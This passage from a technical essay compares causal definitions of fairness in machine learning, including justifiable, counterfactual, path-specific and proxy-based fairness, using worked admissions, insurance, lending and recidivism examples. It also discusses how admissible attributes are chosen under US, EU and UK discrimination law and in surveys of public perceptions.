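There are two reasons to distinguish demographic parity from counterfactual fairness. First, an algorithm can have parity but fail counterfactual fairness until someone modifies it. In the college where department A admits only qualified men and department B only qualified women, both sexes have the same overall admission rate, but a qualified man who applied to A would have been rejected if he had been a woman. Second, some sensitive attributes share causes with the outcome. In *Fair Inference on Outcomes*, Nabi and Shpitser (2017) imagine an employer who hires 6.0% of applicants with a criminal conviction and 5.2% of those without one. These rates hide strong discrimination against people with convictions, because nearly all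 the men in the data have convictions, nearly all the women have none, and the employer favours men. If convictions were assigned at random, the employer would hire 3.5% of people with one and 12.5% of people without.

A rule can also be counterfactually fair without being justifiably fair. In an example from Kusner and colleagues, an insurer wants to predict accidents. Aggressive drivers prefer red cars and have more accidents. Members of one race also prefer red cars but drive no more aggressively than others. For simplicity, let S be 1 for that race and 0 for others, let U measure aggressiveness, and let X = S + U be a score for preferring red. The insurer can use X − S, which equals U, as its prediction. This is counterfactually fair because changing a person's race would change X and S by the same amount.

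The insurer's formula is not justifiably fair, because changing race while holding the colour score fixed changes the prediction by one unit, whether or not colour is admissible. The formula can be defended on the grounds that a red car is weaker evidence of aggression in a group that likes red anyway, but it also means that two people with the same car pay different prices because of their race. Justifiable fairness does not suit anyone who wants to permit this kind of correction, since one of its experiments always fixes every recorded attribute except S and O.

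Kusner and colleagues criticise definitions based only on interventions because they constrain only average effects. An algorithm could discriminate strongly against half the population and in favour of the other half and still have an average effect of zero. Justifiable fairness reduces this problem by also holding other attributes fixed, but it can only do this for recorded attributes. For example, a college that admits people when exactly one of gender and an unrecorded coin toss equals 1 still satisfies the definition.

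Salimi and colleagues reply that counterfactual fairness also misses this case. The coin's result can't be inferred from the data, so every applicant's chance is one half with either gender. They add that a stricter version in Kusner and colleagues' paper misses it too. But that version requires an applicant's predictions under the two genders to be equal with certainty, and here they always differ, so it does detect the unfairness if the coin counts as a background characteristic.

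### Unresolved discrimination

Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues (2017), in *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning*, proposed the definition closest to justifiable fairness. They call an attribute *resolving* if the sensitive attribute influences it in a way we accept as non-discriminatory, as with department choice at Berkeley. A prediction exhibits *unresolved discrimination* if some directed path from the sensitive attribute to the prediction contains no resolving attribute.

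If the resolving attributes are the admissible ones, having no unresolved discrimination is equivalent to meeting the path criterion, so an analyst who applies that criterion to a causal graph checks both definitions at once. Rule 1 passes, but rule 2 fails because of the path from gender through the hobby to admission.

The two definitions disagree when the sensitive attribute's influences on the prediction cancel out. Kilbertus and colleagues count a forbidden path as discrimination in itself, while justifiable fairness is violated only if the distribution of predictions differs. In the coin-toss college, an arrow runs from gender to admission, so there is unresolved discrimination, although the college is justifiably fair. The graph-based definition seems to give the better verdict here, since every applicant would have received the opposite decision if their gender had been different.

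They also differ on a method for removing unresolved discrimination. Kilbertus and colleagues fix the resolving attribute by intervention, write the prediction in terms of the sensitive attribute and random noise, and choose the weights so that the sensitive attribute cancels out. Applying this to rule 2 suggests a rule 3, which keeps the 10 points for the hobby but subtracts 6 points from every man. If everyone had to apply to department A, rule 3 would admit 60 + 8 − 6 = 62% of men and 60 + 2 = 62% of women, so it is {D}-fair.

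Rule 3 is not justifiably fair, though. If the experiment also fixes the hobby, men who have it are admitted with probability 64% and women with probability 70%. Rule 3 also has a direct arrow from gender to admission, so it exhibits unresolved discrimination under Kilbertus and colleagues' own definition. Their method enforces the weaker condition that averages are equal once the resolving attribute is fixed.

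The method works this way only if the predictor can use the sensitive attribute. Without gender as an input, the college can only give the hobby no weight, which returns it to rule 1. Kilbertus and colleagues point out that this can discard legitimate information. If department affected the hobby, ignoring the hobby would also block the path from gender through department and hobby to admission, even though that path contains a resolving attribute.

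To check for unresolved discrimination, an analyst needs the causal graph but not the equations behind it. Kilbertus and colleagues prove that data alone are not enough, using two graphs that generate the same data. In the first, the sensitive attribute affects a score X₁, which alone determines how likely the favourable label is. In the second, the sensitive attribute affects the label, the label affects another score X₂, and X₁ is the sum of X₂ and the sensitive attribute. The best prediction of the label is X₁ in both graphs. If X₁ is resolving, the first graph's predictor is free of unresolved discrimination, but the second's is not because it calculates the same number directly from X₂ and the sensitive attribute. The graphs can generate the same data only because faithfulness fails, which Kilbertus and colleagues expect to happen naturally when people design predictors.

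### Proxy discrimination

Kilbertus and colleagues call the view behind unresolved discrimination "skeptic", because it treats every path as suspect unless a resolving attribute justifies it. Their other definition takes a "benevolent" view and allows every path except those through attributes that someone has labelled as proxies. A predictor exhibits no *proxy discrimination* if, for any two values p and p′ of the proxy P,

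Pr(O = o | do(P = p)) = Pr(O = o | do(P = p′))

With the hobby as the proxy, rule 1 passes and rule 2 fails by 10 points, the full effect of giving everyone the hobby rather than no one. This differs from the 6 points that gender contributes through the hobby because it measures the effect of the hobby itself.

An advantage of the definition is that it does not require an intervention on sex or race. It is much clearer what it means to change the name on an application than to change the applicant's sex, so Hu and Kohler-Hausmann's objection has less force here. However, the definition covers only the listed proxies. A college that ignored the hobby and admitted only men would satisfy the definition, as long as nobody had listed gender itself as a proxy.

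Salimi and colleagues show that discrimination can go undetected even when gender is on the list of proxies. In the college that admits only qualified men to one department and only qualified women to the other, the admission rate would be one quarter whether everyone were made a man or everyone were made a woman, so the equation holds. The same would happen with a more typical proxy, such as first names from which the committees infer gender. Justifiable fairness detects the discrimination by holding department fixed.

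Two other definitions from Kilbertus and colleagues can detect the problem in this example. The college exhibits unresolved discrimination because there is an arrow from gender to admission. *Individual proxy discrimination*, which compares the effect of the proxy among people with the same features, also detects the problem if department is one of those features.

Removing proxy discrimination takes more knowledge than the definition suggests. Suppose the proxy P adds βP to a feature X. Basing the predictor on X − βP removes the proxy's influence. But the analyst cannot find β just by regressing X on P, because the sensitive attribute may affect both X and P, and the regression would then mix its influence with the proxy's. The analyst needs a causal estimate of β, which is often difficult to get.

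### Path-specific fairness

Nabi and Shpitser define discrimination as an effect of the sensitive attribute along paths that someone has declared unfair. This definition requires a judgment about each path rather than each attribute. To measure the effect, they change the sensitive attribute along the unfair paths and leave it unchanged along the others.

In the admissions example, suppose that the path through the hobby is unfair. We take female applicants, keep their choice of department, and give them the hobby as often as men have it:

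Effect = Σ Pr(O = 1 | d, h) Pr(d | woman) Pr(h | man) − Σ Pr(O = 1 | d, h) Pr(d | woman) Pr(h | woman)

where both sums run over departments d and hobbies h. Under rule 1 the effect is zero. Under rule 2 it is 40% − 34% = 6 points, the same as the gap with department fixed. The path through department contributes the other 16 points of rule 2's gap. Rule 3 passes if the college treats the hobby path and the direct path as one bundle, since +6 and −6 cancel, and fails if it tests each path separately.

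Nabi and Shpitser also let the user set a lower and an upper bound on the unfair effect, and their method searches for the distribution closest to the original data whose effect lies between them. Justifiable fairness as Salimi and colleagues define it has no such tolerance, so an algorithm must satisfy every equation.

Silvia Chiappa developed an individual version, in which a decision is fair to a person if it matches the one they would have received had their sensitive attribute been different along the unfair paths only (*Causal Machine Learning*, 2022). The method in *Path-Specific Counterfactual Fairness* (2018) corrects the attributes on those paths instead of discarding them. For example, it is meant to remove the part of an applicant's hobbies that is due to gender and keep the rest. If the correction uses the applicant's gender, it can fail justifiable fairness for the same reason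 as rule 3.

Path-specific fairness can also forbid the path from gender through hobby and department to admission while allowing gender's direct influence on department, which no labelling of attributes can do. Suppose the hobby makes people of either gender 20 percentage points more likely to apply to department A, and men are 60 points more likely than women to have it. The hobby then raises the share of men applying to A by 0.6 × 20 = 12 points more than the share of women. Because applicants' chance of admission is 40 points higher in A, this path adds 0.4 × 12 = 4.8 points to the gap in admission rates even under rule 1, and path-specific fairness can count that as unfair.

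But we may not be able to calculate the effect along a chosen set of paths from data. Suppose the college, like justifiable fairness, allows any path through department and forbids only the path on which the hobby affects admission directly. To calculate the forbidden effect, we would need the committee to see the hobby each applicant would have as a man, while the applicant chooses a department based on the hobby they would have as a woman. We never observe both hobbies for the same person, so the effect generally can't be calculated even if every attribute is recorded. K-fairness avoids this problem by assigning everyone to the same department.

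Nabi and Shpitser think that an analyst in this position should make further assumptions openly or wait for a better method, because a wrong correction could preserve discrimination. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *PC-Fairness*, instead calculate bounds on the effect. Their definition covers most earlier causal definitions as special cases. Bounds can be enough to show that a rule is fair or unfair, but not if they are wide and include zero.

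### Business-necessity sets

None of the definitions so far limits how much influence may pass through an allowed attribute. If the college admitted everyone who applied to department A and nobody who applied to B, the gap between men and women would grow to 40 points, and the rule would still be justifiably fair.

Plečko and Bareinboim's causal fairness analysis does limit how much permitted influences can affect the prediction. The user chooses a *business-necessity set* of influences that the decision-maker may use. *Reconciling Predictive and Statistical Parity* (2023) requires that influences outside the set have no effect on the prediction, and that influences inside it have the same effect on the prediction as on the true outcome.

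Suppose the outcome that matters is completing the degree, and 50% of applicants to department A would complete it, compared with 30% for B. Gender then changes the chance of completion by 0.4 × 20 = 8 points through department. Rule 1 fails because it changes the chance of admission by 16 points through the same path, twice the difference in completion. An 8-point change would have been acceptable. Rule 2 also fails, partly because of the hobby.

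The simplest version of the framework is too coarse for this example. Its template graph distinguishes only direct effects, indirect effects and spurious effects (those due to common causes). Department and hobby are both part of the indirect effect, so the user would have to allow both or neither. To allow only one, the user needs a more detailed graph and path-specific effects, which bring the difficulties just described.

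The framework also depends on a trustworthy outcome. If past committees' admission decisions serve as the "true outcome", matching them preserves whatever those committees did within the business-necessity set. Justifiable fairness does not need a trustworthy outcome, but it does not prevent a rule from exaggerating an admissible difference.

### Do causal definitions make everyone worse off?

In *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences* (2022), Nilforoshan, Gaebler and colleagues argue that causal definitions of fairness can harm the groups they are meant to protect. They imagine a college with a limited number of places. Each stakeholder values an admitted student at the student's probability of graduating, plus a bonus λ if the student belongs to an underrepresented group. The size of λ can differ between stakeholders but is never negative. A policy is *strongly Pareto dominated*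 if every stakeholder would prefer the same alternative policy that fits the available places.

"Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences" proves that, for almost every distribution of applicants, any policy that satisfies counterfactual fairness or path-specific fairness is strongly dominated. The same holds for two definitions that compare admission rates among people who would have the same outcomes. A fifth definition, *counterfactual predictive parity*, requires that equal shares of the rejected applicants in each group would have graduated if admitted. Policies that satisfy it are not always dominated, but they are in some common cases. "Almost every" means that exceptions exist but are as rare as a randomly drawn real number that is exactly one half.

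The proof starts from the fact that an undominated policy must set a threshold of value for each group and admit the people above it. The thresholds may differ between groups, but part of the fairness condition makes them depend on one another, so the number of places determines them all. This leaves at most one candidate policy, and a small change in the distribution of applicants is enough to make it violate the rest of the fairness condition.

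In a simulation with 100,000 applicants, Nilforoshan and colleagues found that, for each of the five definitions, there was a policy that would have admitted more students from the underrepresented group and produced more graduates. Under counterfactual fairness and path-specific fairness, the only permitted policy was a lottery in which every applicant had the same chance.

1. Take the kind of applicant, described by race and test score, with the highest chance of admission.
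2. The definition requires this chance to equal an average over the kinds of applicant that the same person might have been if their race had been different.
3. An average can equal the maximum only if everything in it equals the maximum. If the person could have had any test score, every applicant of the other race must therefore have this same chance.
4. Everyone else's chance must also equal an average over applicants of that race, so it is the same too.

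The argument fails if changing race would shift every score by the same amount, because two thresholds that differ by that amount would then be fair. Nilforoshan and colleagues consider such a uniform shift unusual. They also note that if the college recorded applicants' ages, and race did not affect age, the college could select by age but still not by test score.

Justifiable fairness is not one of the five definitions, and whether it has the same problem depends on the admissible attributes. Suppose they include everything that helps predict graduation. The college can then use them alone to admit the applicants with the best predicted chances. This policy is justifiably fair, and no other policy produces more graduates, so a stakeholder with λ = 0 cannot prefer an alternative, and the policy is not strongly dominated. This does not contradict the theorem on path-specific fairness, which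 assumes that changing an applicant's group along the forbidden paths can alter the applicant's value in many different ways. Here, changing the group could alter that value only by the bonus λ.

However, a justifiably fair policy can be strongly dominated if an inadmissible attribute helps to predict graduation. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for 50 places, and the only other recorded attribute is whether they belong to a mathematics club, as 80 of the men and 20 of the women do. Gender affects membership, and 90% of members would graduate, compared with 50% of the others. If membership is inadmissible, only a lottery is justifiably fair. On average it admits 25 women and produces 35 graduates. The college could instead admit all 20 female members, 6 other women and 24 male members. Every stakeholder prefers this policy, which admits 26 women and produces about 43 graduates.

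Making membership admissible solves this problem. A lottery among members would then be justifiably fair and would produce 45 graduates, the most possible, but it would admit only about 10 women. A college that wants more women without losing many graduates has to take gender into account, and justifiable fairness forbids that no matter which attributes are admissible.

One objection to Nilforoshan and colleagues' theorem is that it assumes stakeholders care only about who gets in and who graduates. It leaves out preferences about how the college decides, such as the view that it is wrong to reject a woman for not belonging to a club that mostly attracts men. Someone with that view would accept fewer graduates to avoid such rejections. Nilforoshan and colleagues prefer to choose policies by their consequences, including any value people place on diversity. They acknowledge that this requires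 estimates of what each decision would cause and agreement on what people want.

Another reply is that the calculation covers only one round of decisions. Kusner and colleagues suggest that fair lending to female business owners, even at some initial cost to banks, could increase the number of successful businesses run by women and gradually weaken the prejudice against them. This is possible, but they don't estimate how large the effect would be.

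The trade-off can also be measured. *Fairness-Accuracy Trade-Offs* (2024) calculates how much a predictor's error grows when it stops using each causal path, and compares this with the gain in fairness. In several real datasets, fairness and accuracy were almost always in tension. This supports Nilforoshan and colleagues' claim that there is a trade-off, but the method also shows an institution how much accuracy it loses by forbidding each path. A college could learn that ignoring hobbies barely affects accuracy while ignoring test scores reduces it a great deal, and consider this when deciding what to allow.

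### Choosing between the definitions

The *Survey on Causal-based Machine Learning Fairness Notions* ranks 19 definitions by how hard they are to use in practice. It uses Judea Pearl's "causation ladder", whose rungs are observation, intervention and counterfactuals. Justifiable fairness requires only interventions, while counterfactual and path-specific fairness require counterfactuals, the top rung, because they combine what a person is actually like with what they would have been like in another group.

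Justifiable fairness suits an institution that can agree on a list of admissible attributes but could not defend detailed claims about what each individual would have been like with a different sensitive attribute. It is a poor choice if the institution wants to use the sensitive attribute to correct for bias or to favour a disadvantaged group. Counterfactual fairness makes more sense when even the apparently legitimate attributes reflect injustice and there is a credible model of how they do. Path-specific fairness fits best when an attribute's legitimacy depends on how the sensitive attribute influenced it, provided the data can identify the effect. Proxy discrimination is useful for narrower questions, such as whether names affect callbacks.

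*What-is and How-to for Fairness in Machine Learning* (2022) classifies unresolved and proxy discrimination as group-level and counterfactual fairness as individual-level. This distinction is less clear for a rule that satisfies the path criterion. Such a rule is fair at group level, but it also guarantees that changing the sensitive attribute while holding the admissible attributes fixed would not change any individual's prediction.

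| Definition | Level | Knowledge needed | Treatment of mediators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Justifiable fairness | Group | List of admissible attributes, and either a causal graph or the results of interventions | Allows any influence that passes through an admissible attribute |
| Counterfactual fairness | Individual | Which attributes S does not affect, or a full model with background characteristics | Allows no influence through any mediator |
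| No unresolved discrimination | Group | List of resolving attributes and a causal graph | Allows any path that contains a resolving attribute |
| No proxy discrimination | Group | List of proxies and the effect of changing them | Allows everything except the influence of the listed proxies |
| Path-specific fairness | Group (Nabi and Shpitser) or individual (Chiappa) | Causal graph, a verdict on each path, and assumptions that identify the effects | Judges each path through a mediator separately |
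| Business-necessity sets | Group | Causal graph, list of permitted influences, and a trustworthy outcome | Permitted influences must match their effect on the outcome; others must have no effect |

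## Deciding which attributes are admissible

Justifiable fairness takes the list of admissible attributes as given. Salimi and colleagues state that only users can supply this list, and their theorems hold for any list, even an unreasonable one. Users can base the list on the law, an attribute's relevance to the task, how much control people have over the attribute, or the judgement of the people affected.

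Whether an attribute is admissible depends on the decision and the sensitive attribute. Physical strength, which differs by sex, may be a fair basis for hiring warehouse workers but not accountants. *On the Need and Applicability of Causality for Fair Machine Learning* (Binkyte, Grozdanovski and Zhioua, 2022) gives a hiring example in which political belief is the sensitive attribute. They argue that an employer can justify a gap between liberal and conservative applicants by their records of community service, but not by their home addresses. They call community service an "explaining" variable and home address a "proxy" variable. A path counts as justified if at least one attribute on it is explaining, which is equivalent to the path criterion. They suggest that experts in the field should sort the attributes, but the experts would still need a criterion for doing so.

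### Business necessity in US law

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids employers to discriminate because of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), the Supreme Court applied it to practices that are "fair in form, but discriminatory in operation", an effect lawyers call *disparate impact*. Duke Power had required a high-school education or a pass in a general intelligence test. In North Carolina, where the company operated, 34% of white men and 12% of Black men had finished high school, according to the 1960 census. The lower courts had found no intent to discriminate, but the Supreme Court ruled against the company because neither requirement was "significantly related to successful job performance". An employer could keep a requirement with such effects only by showing a business necessity.

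The Court made these cases harder to win in *Wards Cove* (1989), and Congress partly reversed that decision in 1991. According to the Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), an opinion from the Justice Department that is hostile to the doctrine, a case now has three steps:

1. The worker shows that a particular employment practice causes a disparate impact.
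2. The employer shows that the practice is "job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity".
3. The worker can still win by showing that the employer refuses to adopt an equally effective alternative with less disparate impact.

Step 2 is the closest thing in US law to a test of admissibility. In these terms, a diploma was inadmissible for the jobs at Duke Power, but it could be admissible for a job that really needs one.

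Step 3 has no counterpart in justifiable fairness. Suppose a written test and a work sample predict performance equally well, but 60% of men and 30% of women pass the written test, while 50% of men and 45% of women pass the work sample. An employer could label either one admissible, and a model that used it alone would be justifiably fair. But the employer would have trouble defending the written test under Title VII. Anyone who relies on the law to decide which attributes are admissible should therefore compare each attribute with its alternatives before admitting it.

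Title VII does not define "job related" or "business necessity". In 1978 the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, and three other federal bodies adopted the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. The guidelines treat a selection procedure with an adverse impact as discriminatory unless the employer has validated it, roughly by producing evidence that it measures or predicts job performance.

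### US policy since April 2025

The federal government has since turned against disparate-impact liability. Executive Order 14281 of 23 April 2025 directed agencies to eliminate it from their guidance, regulations and enforcement, according to the National Consumer Law Center's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections Regulation B*. In December 2025 the Justice Department rescinded parts of its rules under Title VI, which covers recipients of federal money. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) then removed the "effects test", its version of disparate impact, from the rules under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. This took effect on 21 July 2026, according to Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*. Also in July, the Education Department stopped treating school policies that disproportionately harm one group as discriminatory unless the discrimination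 is intentional, according to ABC News' *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026). The Federal Trade Commission abandoned disparate-impact cases in August, according to Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases*.

For employment, the main document is the Office of Legal Counsel's opinion to the EEOC, issued on 9 June 2026. The office concluded that the Uniform Guidelines are unconstitutional because they pressure employers to take race into account. It held that a practice meets the business-necessity standard if it is "rational, convenient, or helpful" for a valid business purpose, and that background checks, aptitude tests and SAT scores are presumptively job-related. If this reading prevailed, almost any attribute an employer might use would be legally admissible. A list of admissible attributes based on law alone would then reduce justifiable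 fairness to its weakest form, which forbids only a direct effect of the sensitive attribute.

However, the opinion binds only the EEOC and is not a court ruling or a change in legislation, as Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact* points out. Workers can still sue under Title VII and state law, according to the National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026). Employers are losing federal guidance on defending against such suits. The commission has withdrawn its 2012 advice on screening applicants with criminal histories, according to *EEOC votes to rescind Obama-era conviction and arrest record guidance* (Colvin, 2026). It has also sent a proposal to rescind the Uniform Guidelines to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. The National Law Review noted that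 the official agenda projected a final rule in November 2026 and an effective date in January 2027.

The opinion also affects how an institution should explain its list of admissible attributes. The office argues that even a neutral measure is intentional discrimination if its purpose is to alter the racial balance. It cites *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), in which the New Haven fire department discarded the results of a promotion exam because white firefighters had done better than others. The Supreme Court held that this violated Title VII because the department had no strong basis in evidence for expecting to lose a disparate-impact case. An employer who calls an attribute inadmissible because it has little to do with the job therefore faces less legal risk than one who does so because of its effect on the racial balance.

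### Objective justification in the EU and the UK

Under the EU's Race Equality Directive of 2000, a neutral criterion that puts people of one ethnic origin at a particular disadvantage is *indirect discrimination* unless it is objectively justified. To be justified, it must serve a legitimate aim and be an appropriate and necessary way to achieve it. Other directives apply the same test to sex, religion, disability, age and sexual orientation in employment. The test goes back to *Bilka-Kaufhaus* (1986), a case about a German department store that excluded many part-time workers, most of them women, from its pension scheme. The European Court of Justice held that the store had to show a real need for the exclusion. In Great Britain, the Equality Act 2010 requires such a criterion to be "a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim".

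The European standard, "necessary", is much stricter than the Office of Legal Counsel's "rational, convenient, or helpful". An attribute that makes a model slightly more accurate could meet the American standard but fail the European one if the firm could do nearly as well without it. A company that uses the same model in the US and Europe may therefore need a separate list of admissible attributes for each.

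European and British law also require less causal knowledge from the person who complains. In *Essop v Home Office* (2017), civil servants had to pass a skills test to be eligible for promotion. Black and minority ethnic candidates passed at about 40% of the rate of white candidates, and nobody knew why. The UK Supreme Court held that the claimants had to show only that the test put their group at a disadvantage, not why it did. The employer then had to justify the test. An institution that applies justifiable fairness should treat such a test the same way. If scores differ between groups for unknown reasons, it should not assume that the sensitive attribute has no influence on them.

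### Relevance and control

Relevance to the task is the most common reason for admitting an attribute, but it is easy to confuse with predictive power. For example, researchers use the Adult dataset of US census records to predict whether a person has a high income, and marital status helps with this. Salimi and colleagues point out that one reason is that the data record household income for married people and contain more married men than married women. Marital status thus predicts the label partly because of how income was measured, and that part of its predictive power does not reflect what a person earns. To judge relevance, one has to ask why an attribute predicts the label and whether it would still do so if the label were accurate.

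A person's control over an attribute matters because it seems fairer to judge people by what they do than by what happens to them, but control is a poor test on its own. The law protects religion even though people can change it, and few object to an insurer that charges young drivers more, even though people can't change their age. Control is also a matter of degree. Someone who works 25 hours a week may have chosen to, or may have found no affordable childcare. Lack of control is a reason to examine an attribute more closely, especially when the sensitive attribute is what limits people's choices.

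### Asking people

Surveys can show which attributes people consider fair to use. *Human Perceptions of Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making* (Grgić-Hlača, Redmiles and colleagues, 2018) surveyed 576 people about predicting whether a defendant will reoffend. Most accepted using the current charges and the defendant's own criminal history. They were much less willing to accept using the criminal history of the defendant's family and friends.

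The researchers also asked about eight properties of each attribute: its reliability, its relevance, its privacy, the person's control over it, whether it causes the outcome, whether using it creates a vicious cycle, whether using it creates disparities, and whether membership of a sensitive group causes it. From a person's answers, they could predict with over 85% accuracy whether that person would call the attribute fair. The eight properties make a useful checklist for anyone listing admissible attributes. People often disagreed about the same attribute, partly because they held different beliefs about the facts, such as whether the attribute makes crime more likely. Evidence could resolve some of these disagreements.

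The wording of a survey question also affects which attributes end up on the admissible list. In *Beyond Distributive Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making* (2018), Grgić-Hlača, Zafar and colleagues asked whether it is fair to use an attribute at all, whether it is fair if this makes predictions more accurate, and whether it is fair even if this increases the disparity between groups. The question about disparity is the closest to a question about admissibility, because an admissible attribute is allowed to carry a group difference into the prediction. A survey limited to whether an attribute is fair to use will tend to produce too long a list.

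Judgements about which attributes are fair also depend on who is asked. Grgić-Hlača, Lima and colleagues (2022), in *Dimensions of Diversity in Human Perceptions of Algorithmic Fairness*, found that political views and personal experience of bail decisions influenced these judgements. Van Berkel, Goncalves and colleagues (2019), in *Crowdsourcing Perceptions of Fair Predictors for Machine Learning*, had 90 online workers judge predictors of reoffending in groups of varying composition. Participants in more diverse groups agreed with the majority more often. This suggests that discussion can narrow disagreement, but few people who answer such surveys will ever be defendants, and members of a minority can be outvoted on every attribute that mainly harms them.

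### Exempt features

Dutta, Venkatesh and colleagues (2020), in *An Information-Theoretic Quantification of Discrimination with Exempt Features*, formalise the same choice differently. They start from the business-necessity defence and let the user name *critical* features, such as a coding test for a software job. They exempt any discrimination that these features account for and measure how much remains, whereas justifiable fairness is a binary criterion of fair or unfair.

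The measure builds on *mutual information*, written I(S; O), which is the amount that the prediction O reveals about the sensitive attribute S. It is zero when the two are independent. With critical features **A**, one can split it into two parts:

I(S; O) = unique information + redundant information

The redundant part is what **A** also reveals about S, and it is exempt. The unique part is what O reveals and **A** does not. The dependence that remains after conditioning on **A** splits in a similar way:

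I(S; O | **A**) = unique information + synergistic information

The synergistic part appears only when one looks at O and **A** together, as when conditioning on a collider creates an association. Conditional statistical parity requires all of I(S; O | **A**) to be zero, so it penalises this part too.

Both fictional colleges in the earlier example admit men and women at equal overall rates, so I(S; O) is zero and the unique part must be zero too. Zero is the right value for College II, which selects by qualifications, but the wrong one for College I, which selects by hobbies. Dutta and colleagues prove that no measure computed from observed data alone can have all the properties they want. Their main measure therefore uses a causal model with unrecorded background characteristics to find influences that cancel out in the data.

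Anyone who can supply such a model can find out how much of a gap falls outside the exemption and remove only that part. The user still has to decide which features are critical, which raises the same arguments as deciding which attributes are admissible.

### The assignments in Adult and COMPAS

Most experiments on justifiable fairness use two datasets, Adult and COMPAS. The COMPAS data contain records of offenders in Broward County, Florida, from 2013 and 2014, and the task is to predict who will reoffend. Salimi and colleagues treat gender as sensitive in Adult and race as sensitive in COMPAS. The table gives the roles they assign to the main attributes and a possible objection to each.

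| Dataset | Attribute | Role | Possible objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | Education | Admissible | Barriers may have kept women out of some subjects |
| Adult | Occupation | Admissible | Employers may have steered women into lower-paid work |
| Adult | Hours per week | Admissible | Caring for children limits many women's hours |
| Adult | Age | Admissible | Employment and credit laws protect age itself |
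| Adult | Marital status | Inadmissible | A lender may reasonably want to know if a household has two incomes |
| COMPAS | Prior convictions | Admissible | They depend on where the police patrol |
| COMPAS | Charge degree | Admissible | Prosecutors have discretion over charges |
| COMPAS | Age | Admissible | Nobody controls their age |

Salimi and colleagues justify these roles mainly by saying that they are common in the literature. That is enough for comparing algorithms, since every algorithm uses the same list, but a court or an employer could not rely on it. For Adult, they acknowledge that gender influences education and occupation, which in turn influence income. They count these effects as fair in the experiment, though an economist studying the pay gap might count them as part of the problem.

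In the COMPAS assignment, Salimi and colleagues name no inadmissible attributes because they aim only to remove the direct influence of race. Any model that uses just the three admissible attributes is therefore justifiably fair, even if it relies entirely on prior convictions. Good fairness scores under this assignment are not evidence that a method can block proxies.

### When an admissible attribute records past discrimination

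A conviction requires both an offence and the police finding out about it. Suppose that 40% of people in each of two groups have committed a drug offence. The police patrol one group's neighbourhoods heavily and catch half of its offenders, but they catch only a fifth of the other group's. For simplicity, suppose also that nobody is wrongly convicted.

| | Heavily policed group | Lightly policed group |
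|---|---|---|
| Have committed an offence | 40% | 40% |
| Have a conviction | 20% | 8% |
| Have committed an offence, among those without a conviction | 25% | 35% |

A model that labels everyone with a conviction as high-risk will label 20% of one group and 8% of the other, although both groups behave the same way. This model is justifiably fair if prior convictions are admissible. The last row shows that a clean record also means different things in the two groups.

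One reply is that this objection applies to the list of admissible attributes, not to the definition. Anyone who finds the example unfair can declare prior convictions inadmissible, and the model will then fail to meet the definition. This is correct, but convictions also reflect what people have done, and labeling them admissible or inadmissible does not let us keep that part and discard the part due to policing.

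A narrower attribute can reduce this drawback. Police find much drug possession through patrols, but learn of burglaries and assaults mostly from victims. A court could therefore admit convictions for violent crime and exclude those for possession. This helps to the extent that race affects the recording of violent crime less than the recording of possession.

Another option is to correct the record, for example by giving less weight to convictions from heavily policed areas, but the definition restricts how this can be done. A correction based on race itself would give race a direct effect on the prediction, which is never allowed. A correction based on the intensity of policing creates a new path from race through neighbourhood and policing to the prediction. The model then violates the definition unless someone explicitly adds policing intensity to the list of admissible attributes, which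 may be reasonable.

Prior convictions may predict reoffending well, but that is a weak argument for treating them as admissible if the label also comes from police and court records. People in heavily policed areas are more likely to have a past conviction and more likely to have any new offence detected, so prior convictions and recorded reoffending would be correlated even if past offenders were no more likely than others to offend again.

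The reasoning in *Griggs* can be applied to tainted attributes in general. Black workers in North Carolina had fewer diplomas partly because of inferior, segregated schools. The Supreme Court asked whether the job required a diploma. It did not forbid the requirement because of that history alone, or excuse it because the schools were to blame and not the company. By this standard, a history of discrimination raises the burden of proof for using an attribute, but a strong enough need can meet it. Whether decisions about someone's liberty need to consider prior convictions is disputed, and the role of prior convictions in the COMPAS experiments doesn't settle the question.

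### Why two roles are too few

With only two roles, admissible and inadmissible, any attribute not listed as admissible is inadmissible by default, even a harmless one such as qualifications at College II. The college can still use qualifications under the path criterion.

The default does harm when an institution enforces fairness by removing the influence of everything inadmissible. Suppose College II now trains a model that may use only department. In the past data, department A admitted 50 of 60 applicants (83%) and department B admitted 50 of 140 (36%). If the model admits people at these rates, it will admit 40.5% of the men and 59.5% of the women, because far more women than men apply to A. The model is justifiably fair, but it ignores qualifications and creates a 19-point gap between men's and women's admission rates where there was none.

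*CausalPre* (Zheng, Jiang and Tan, 2025) avoids this by letting the label depend on admissible attributes and also on additional attributes, which are irrelevant to the sensitive attribute. College II could then keep using qualifications. Age in the Adult data is arguably an additional attribute too, since gender does not influence age.

The new class adds a risk because additional attributes need no justification. An attribute put there by mistake can let discrimination affect predictions unchecked. Before calling an attribute additional, one should at least check whether its values differ between groups. A difference needs an explanation, though it does not prove that the sensitive attribute influences the other attribute.

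An attribute can predict the sensitive attribute without being influenced by it, so lack of influence is not enough to make an attribute "irrelevant". For example, a person's ethnicity does not influence where their grandparents were born, so no directed path runs from ethnicity through the grandparents' birthplace to a loan decision. A lender who used birthplace would therefore satisfy the path criterion. But the influence runs the other way, and birthplace can be an excellent guide to ethnicity, so it should not count as additional.

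### Zip code in lending

Some attributes are hard to classify even with more roles. Zheng and colleagues discuss a lender that wants to predict who will default. Race is sensitive and wealth is admissible, but zip code could be treated as admissible or not. It is a proxy for race, but it also carries information about the local economy. If a town depends on one large factory that is about to close, residents are at greater risk of default than their current wealth suggests.

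Making zip code admissible would allow any influence of race through residence, including the effects of segregation, but making it inadmissible would discard the information about the factory. Zheng and colleagues propose to keep the legitimate part of the information in zip code by estimating an unrecorded attribute that is independent of race.

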